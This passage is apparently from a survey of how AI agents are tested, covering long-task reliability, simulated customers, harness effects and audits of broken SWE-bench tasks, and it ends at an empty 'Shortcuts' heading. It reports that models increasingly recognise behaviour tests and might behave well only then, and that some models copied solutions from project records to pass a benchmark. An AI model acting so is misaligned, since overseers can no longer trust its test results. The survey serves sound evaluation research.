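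A spreadsheet does this sum perfectly, so the task matters only as a stand-in for longer work. The same weakness also appears in less artificial settings. In *KellyBench* (2026), where models place bets over a season, they often described a good strategy but didn't check that their code implemented it. One model wrote that it would run a command properly this time, then sent the same broken command again.

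Execution errors can be removed at a price. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For an even chance of that, a model working alone would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million. The system instead used a separate model call for each move and kept asking until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. Suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time, that votes are independent and that all wrong votes agree. The chance that the wrong answer gets four votes ahead first is then

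1 / (1 + (0.99 / 0.01)⁴)

or about one in 96 million.

Voting lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong. If 40% of votes are right, the wrong answer wins about 84% of the time under the same rule. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves that a model usually gets wrong in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of counters swap places. They gave GPT-5.2 the strategy, set it to low reasoning effort and had it choose each move by voting. It solved 96% of attempts with 16 counters a side and none with 15. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but at 15 counters it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Other models had trouble with different moves.

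Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves ahead whenever votes disagreed, and pooled predictions from neighbouring positions. With these changes, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every attempt with 15 counters and in 80% of attempts with 17. Measuring only average accuracy would not have revealed the cause of the failure or how to fix it.

Recent models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each stage has to trigger the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, a coding harness. The extra stages may also have been harder to design, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of length than a puzzle with fixed rules would provide.

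### Reasoning without written steps

Written reasoning gives a model somewhere to keep intermediate results. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested this way, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a two-step test in which the model must work out which person a question refers to and then give that person's birth year, without writing the name down. When the question named the person directly, every model scored at least 99.1%. With the extra step, most models scored close to random guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Most of that model's advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

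A different model design can help with multi-step reasoning. *SanSi* (2026) tests a model that passes its input through the same layers several times before answering. In one task, each person says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model has to work out whether the last person is truthful. An ordinary model with 4 billion parameters maintained at least 75% accuracy only for chains of up to three people. With four passes, the looped model maintained that accuracy for chains of up to 11 people, although it had trained on chains of at most eight.

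Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general method either. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small models from scratch to find paths through a network. Models that wrote out their steps did well on paths of familiar length but poorly on longer ones, where models that reasoned internally did better. All three studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, so they show how this kind of reasoning develops but not how well the best models of late 2026 can do it.

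### Open mathematical problems

During 2026, AI systems solved several open mathematical problems, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line. Nobody had published solutions for the models to memorise, and one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. It is therefore very hard to maintain that language models can only imitate reasoning from their training data. The collapses of 2024 and 2025 are better understood as limits of particular models under particular restrictions, often without tools.

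These proofs don't show how often a model reasons correctly. If a system finds a valid proof in 2% of attempts, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. A proof checker can then pick out the valid proof, so the published result is sound even though most attempts fail. Tax returns have no such checker, so an accountant with 200 different drafts couldn't identify a correct one the same way.

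First Proof's October 2026 round partly avoids this issue, because each system had only one attempt per problem and its failures count too. But the problems are fully stated, and a model that can prove a difficult theorem may still fail to notice that a client left something out.

Open problems are also hard to use as tests. Their answers can't leak, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are, and a model that fails may have been trying to prove something false. Testers also can't make an open problem slightly longer to see where performance begins to drop.

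### A worked design

An invented tax form can combine the useful features of these experiments. A program creates a taxpayer, a form with a chosen number of lines and a set of numbered rule cards. For each line, the model must request the card whose number matches the current amount, apply its rule and write down the new amount. Because the program makes up the rules, the model can't have memorised them. *Alien Biology* proposes a similar but larger test, in which an agent must discover by experiment how invented organisms work.

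Suppose the taxpayer has an income of 412 crowns, three children, five goats, six rooms and two boats. One of the children spent the summer abroad. The correct solution is:

| Line | Card requested | Rule on the card | New amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | Subtract 15 for each child | 367 |
| 2 | 367 | Add 4 for each goat | 387 |
| 3 | 387 | Subtract 9 for each room | 333 |
| 4 | 333 | Subtract a third | 222 |

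**Hidden dependencies.** The need for the number of rooms becomes apparent only after the model has finished line 2. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence, and its work as the number of operations. Many tasks that seem long have little depth. Of the 296 automatically generated computer tasks that a model solved in the paper's audit, 94% took no more than three turns when the model was told that turns were limited. On the tax form, a limit of two card requests per line leaves room for corrections but stops the model from simply collecting every card.

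The tester varies depth by making forms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lines. Each form has a flat version with the same number of cards and sums, but every line starts from an amount printed in the folder, so the model can request all the cards at once. If the model does well on the flat form and badly on the chained one, the problem is depth rather than the amount of work.

A program recalculates each line from the model's own previous amount, which separates new errors from inherited ones. If the model leaves out the child who went abroad, it writes 382 on line 1 and receives card 382, which has a different but plausible rule. If it applies that rule correctly, the step counts as correct, although the final amount will probably be wrong. The program also records whether each error came from the wrong card, the wrong fact or the wrong sum. In another version, the tester supplies the right cards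 in order, so any remaining errors come from applying them.

To measure how well a model repairs errors, the tester can print on each card the remainder when the correct amount is divided by seven. If the correct amount is 367, the card shows 3. An incorrect amount of 382 leaves a remainder of 4, so a model that checks will notice the mistake. This check would expose about six in seven random errors.

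Some facts, such as the boats and the summer abroad, are distractions that have no effect on the tax. The tester varies the number of these facts while keeping the form the same length, and has a few people read the folders to confirm that the facts are irrelevant.

Before using a form, the tester runs a solver on it and removes each line, one at a time, to confirm that the final amount changes. Huang and colleagues similarly checked their own tasks. When they removed the key step from a stage of the solution, the grader detected the omission in 598 of 604 cases.

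Researchers can then test the simple formula against the results. If a model completes 92% of the 8-line forms, and errors are independent and equally likely on every line, it should complete 0.92⁸, or 51%, of the 64-line forms. A much lower result would suggest that steps become less reliable as the form goes on, and a much higher result would suggest the opposite. With only 100 eight-line forms, however, the margin of error on the 92% means the prediction could be anywhere from 32% to 80%. With 1,000 forms, the range narrows to between 44% and 59%, and the program can easily generate the extra forms.

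In a version with no solution, the tester removes the number of rooms from the folder. The model should stop at line 3 and report that this number is missing. A matching version leaves out the number of boats instead, which the calculation doesn't need, so the model should complete it as usual. Without this second version, a model could score well by declaring every folder incomplete. To get full marks, the model must also name the missing fact, because a tax preparer would have to ask the client for it.

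## Agent tests in simulated environments

On the invented tax form, a model can report that a fact is missing, but it has nobody to ask. Some agent tests, such as TaxLab, simulate someone the model can ask. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents handle requests for an online shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer. The name, often written tau-bench, stands for "tool-agent-user".

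### One run with a simulated customer

The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the test includes 115 tasks. At the start of a run, the agent receives 15 tools and a policy document with the shop's rules. Seven of the tools change the database, for example by cancelling an order, and the others perform actions such as looking up an account. The model that plays the customer (originally GPT-4) receives a short description of who the customer is and what they want. The agent can't see this description, and the simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls.

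In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The description adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". A successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The simulated customer makes the request.
2. The agent finds her account from her name and postcode, opens the order and looks up the prices of other beds and chairs.
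3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent therefore explains that she has to choose, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. She chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card.
5. The simulated customer ends the conversation, and the grader checks the result.

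The grader is a short program that calculates

score = database correct × information given

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The database is correct only if it exactly matches the final state the test's designers prepared. The information is complete only if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can take any course, and the agent can look up anything. But if the agent exchanges the bed before returning the bottle, it can no longer return the bottle and scores zero.

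This check is fast and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes. The check also requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each customer's description until they found no more ambiguity.

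Another experiment tested how much the agents relied on the policy document by removing it. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been succeeding through common sense. On the airline tasks, which have more arbitrary rules about things like baggage, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score is therefore better evidence of how well a model follows written rules, which matters in work such as accounting, where few people could guess the rules.

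Later versions make the simulated customer less passive. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which has 114 telecom tasks where both the agent and the customer can use tools, as when a support worker talks someone through repairing a connection. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities across 218 tasks.

### Terminals, screens and unfamiliar games

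A τ-bench agent has a few tools designed for its job, whereas a Terminal-Bench agent types commands into a computer's terminal, so it can install software, write programs and damage its own working environment. Each task consists of an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment and a script that tests the result, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. The agent has to work out the steps itself, and it can reach a solution in far more ways than in τ-bench.

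The current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two tasks. An earlier set of results, in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, has Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%. It also includes costs, which vary much more than the scores of the leading models. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 58.2%, but the full set of runs cost about $600 for Sol and $3,300 for Astra.

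Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, which had new and harder tasks. The same model scored 44.5% on version 4.0, after Terminal-Bench's maintainers had recalibrated the time and memory for each task, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. They now change the first digit of the version number whenever old results need a complete rerun.

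Computer-use tests such as OSWorld require the agent to work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. It can fail by misreading a menu or clicking in the wrong place, even if its plan is correct. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long workflows and allows up to 500 steps. In Snorkel AI's list from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 44.33%, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 with 39.25%. With so few tasks, the margin of error on each score is about nine points, so the two models' order could be due to chance.

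The tests above all tell the agent what to achieve. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, instead consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The agent has to try actions, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Knowing about airlines or operating systems doesn't help. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that people can solve all of the games and that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

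The best models saturated ARC-AGI-3 less than nine months after its release in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100%, but only with a harness that ARC Prize adapted to the model developer's software. Much smaller systems also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card without internet access.

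### Success over repeated runs

An average score doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on a task that it has completed once. Two measures describe this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

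The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Pass@k is suited to tasks whose results can be checked reliably, such as proofs, while pass^k is suited to tasks such as refunds or tax returns, where every customer gets one attempt.

If agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is also 80%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.6⁸) / 2, or 51%. Both have a pass@8 (the chance of at least one success in eight attempts) above 99.9%. A company could give agent B the tasks it always completes and leave the rest to staff, but it couldn't do this with agent A, which fails 20% of the time on every task.

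On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so there were some tasks that it completed nearly every time.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

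pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Many published scores come from a single run per task, which makes even the average score noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If two agents each ran once per task, a two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

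### Other kinds of reliability

An agent can also be unreliable because it reacts badly to a change in wording, or because it is confident when it is wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
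- **Robustness:** how much of the agent's accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

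The study tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 questions, which require searching the web and working with files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and further runs introduced changes and faults.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over this period. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

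GPT-5.5 was one of the newest models in the study. The project's *Agent* page lists its accuracy as 79.5% and its consistency as 0.84 on one benchmark, but 62.8% and 0.61 on the other.

The slow progress is partly a result of how the study defines consistency. For repeated outcomes, its measure is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if an agent always succeeds and also if it always fails. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it 80% of the time falls from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, which helps a developer find out what needs fixing. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from pass^k, which improves when either of them does. Two of the three robustness measures were also close to their maximum for most models,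 so they had little room to rise.

The evidence that agents are inconsistent is harder to dismiss, because they often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. This inconsistency matters less when a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

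### Reasoning effort

Users can choose how much reasoning a model does before each action. More reasoning costs more per action and doesn't always help. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. According to the paper's abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

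Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of them. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out that way, and 21 or more would do so by chance about one time in five. The study is therefore good evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably improve those agents, but poor evidence that it harmed them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, repeats the stronger claim.

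The high setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, with the cost of the whole test in brackets, show how much the effect of effort can depend on the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
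| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, more effort greatly raised the score. It also made the test cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions to finish each game. In the adapted harness, the score was already close to 100% at medium effort.

### Harness effects

The two harnesses in the table differ in how much earlier information they keep available to the model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

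In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 despite having solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes these settings, which retain the model's reasoning and condense the conversation. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

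OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the objection is sound because people can use the same settings in their own products. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different developers under the same conditions. But comparing one model's score in an adapted harness with another's in the standard one would be unfair.

Harnesses don't always matter so much. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared commercial coding harnesses with the ones METR normally uses. It measured the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR's simpler harness, ReAct, runs only the basic loop of actions and results. In its more complicated one, Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one goes ahead.

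Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in ReAct. When METR recalculated the results on random resamples of the data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them. GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe, since Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of resamples, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

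One reason may be that companies design Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. The comparison covers only two models, and METR notes that a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better.

The two findings most likely differ because a harness has the largest effect when it leaves out something the model needs. A model that loses its earlier reasoning in an unfamiliar game may have to work out the rules again. METR's harnesses probably all gave the models enough information and tools for the tasks, so extra features added little.

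Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness built for a particular benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a coding test.

Even moderate harness effects can change which model appears to be best. GPT-5.5 has at least four scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark's leaderboard lists 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, and 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) also reports about 81% from Anthropic's tests and 88.0% from OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4% in Terminus 2 and 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Fable 5 is therefore about two points ahead when both models use Terminus 2, and the two are roughly level when each uses its own developer's harness. GPT-5.5 is about five points ahead if OpenAI's 88.0% is compared with Fable 5's score in Claude Code.

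### Machine resources

An agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the limits on the machine's resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit.

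The score was six percentage points higher without a resource limit. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and the score didn't change significantly because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that had been impossible before. In a statistics task, for instance, some models first install a lot of standard software, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

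Both limits are acceptable, but a strict one favours economical solutions, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of a powerful machine. How much the limit affects scores also depends on the benchmark. On software-repair tasks, which need less memory, raising the limit to five times the baseline increased scores by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than three points with scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to choose resources for version 4.0, and they gave every task a time limit of eight hours. The leading models now rarely run out of time. However, a test with such a generous limit barely measures speed, which may matter to a client with a filing deadline.

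### Control and realism

Most of these experiments would be impossible with real customers. A tester can restore a simulated shop to the same state and repeat a request eight times, or remove the policy document and change nothing else. The tester also knows the correct final state, and mistaken refunds lose no real money.

Designers get this control by simplifying the environment. Yao and colleagues made the shop's database and rules as simple as they could and gave every request exactly one right outcome. Real customers may make requests with several acceptable outcomes, or change their minds halfway through.

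The simulated customer is also a simplification. In one τ-bench run, the customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking that it had the right features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers have limited knowledge too, and agents have to cope with this. That is fair, but a τ-bench score would apply to a real shop only if real customers made similar mistakes about as often as the simulated ones. An agent might also do well with a language model's clear messages but badly with a customer who sends half a sentence and a blurred photograph.

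Simulations often score failures equally even when their real consequences would be very different. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Such an agent scores zero, the same as one that declines the task. The safety metrics of Rabanser and colleagues address this, but they depend on a language model's judgement of violations.

Models may also notice that an environment is artificial. METR's *Notes* summarises a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. This is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, since a model might behave well only when it recognises such a test. It also matters for customer-service tests, which measure rule-following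 as well as skill. An agent that recognises a fake shop might follow the refund policy more carefully than it would with real customers.

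## Audits of agent tests: broken tasks, lax graders and shortcuts

In most agent tests, a program grades the agent's work, and people rarely look at individual results. The program may reject good work or accept bad work, and an agent may pass without doing the task. Much of the evidence about these faults comes from SWE-bench, a family of tests in which agents repair real software.

### From a repaired bug to a test

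*SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source projects in the programming language Python. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A developer wrote a patch (a change to the code) to fix the problem, along with new tests to confirm that the patch worked, and the project's maintainers accepted both.

The benchmark's builders turn the repair into a task by restoring the code to its state before the patch. The agent receives that code and the text of the report, but not the developer's patch or tests. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's repair and passed after it, so they check whether the agent fixed the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the agent broke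 anything else. The agent succeeds only if its code passes every test in both groups.

This is an easy way to collect realistic tasks, but developers write such tests to confirm their own patch, not to judge every possible patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developer's patch converts the password to text first. The test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion also passed.

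### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench also contained many unfair tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard test of coding agents. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers estimated an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks in this set. Nearly half of them come from one project, Django.

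Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

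The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of solving the problem. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair with any other function name fails. Other tests checked for functionality that the task description didn't include. For example, a developer had fixed three problems in a mathematics library with a single patch. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

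The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the leaders were already close to the highest score that could be expected without shortcuts. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Both audits looked mainly at tasks that models failed, so they were poorly suited to finding tests that pass incorrect solutions.

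OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced it. The task was meant to test repair skills rather than memory of Django's later history, though a Django developer might also have known about the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers. Each reproduced the original patch or details of the task description for some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

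### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files, and the benchmark excludes trivial edits. To limit contamination, the builders chose open-source projects whose licences discourage commercial use in training, and bought private code from startups. Only 731 of the tasks are public. To make the tests fairer, people rewrote the task descriptions, added lists of requirements and gave the function names that the tests expected.

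In September 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, at 23.3%. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%, but better models account for only part of the rise. The first runs limited each agent to $2 and 50 turns per task, and Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, says these limits lowered scores. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with 250 turns and no cost limit. Looser limits may explain about 18 points of the 57-point rise.

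OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were classed as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

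OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But an outsider had reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One test required a wrong answer because the developers had made a mistake in their code and repeated it in the test.

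That audit found that lax tests were very common, whereas OpenAI's agent review listed them as the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks. The difference probably comes from how each audit chose its tasks. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes everything produces no failures to investigate. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter left out, so the 30% figure may well be too low.

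### Points from broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points on the sound ones. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have earned at least 10.3 points on broken tasks and passed more than a third of them. These minimums assume that it solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it earned 17.3 points on broken ones and passed 58% of them.

The tests that miss incomplete work are the least mysterious source of these points, because a model can pass them with an ordinary attempt. But they can't account for everything, as the two sets of results show:

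| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest broken tasks among those passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with lax tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on other broken tasks | 26 | 36 |

By either count, the model passed at least a few dozen tasks that should have been very hard to pass honestly. It may have guessed some of the missing details, since a model can often infer a function's expected name from the surrounding code. Some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought.

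Another possible explanation is that the model had access to the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Memorisation seems less likely, at least for models from early 2026, because OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete patch. Comparing pass rates on each type of broken task would help to distinguish these explanations.

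The calculation doesn't apply to lower scores. The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard scores 61.5%, and it could have earned all of that on sound tasks.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Yu and colleagues measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept incorrect patches. They had language models write extra tests for the parts of the code that each repair affects. They then had the models write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to catch them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these, about one in five, failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Language models also decided which patches counted as wrong, so some of these rejections may be mistakes.

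They strengthened about as many tests on SWE-Bench Pro, although its tasks are much harder. So a low top score is not evidence that a benchmark's grader is strict.

A patch that does what the issue report asks may still not be good enough for the project's maintainers. In March 2026, METR reported a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted it or asked for changes as they would in their normal work.

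Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. This time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

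The maintainers rejected patches because they didn't solve the problem, because they broke other code, or because the code was poor (too long, for instance, or not in the project's style). Newer models' mistakes were less serious. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. Stronger tests would catch many of the functional errors but few of the style problems.

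METR cautions that the gap isn't evidence of a fixed limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better prompts might also fix much of the problem. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

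The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be subtracted from a score of late 2026. METR found that acceptance rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak (the standard error is 5.5 points) and the difference largely disappears when only the leading model of each period is counted. The lasting result is that a patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. This also makes it a little less surprising that developers in an earlier METR trial worked more slowly with AI.

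### Shortcuts

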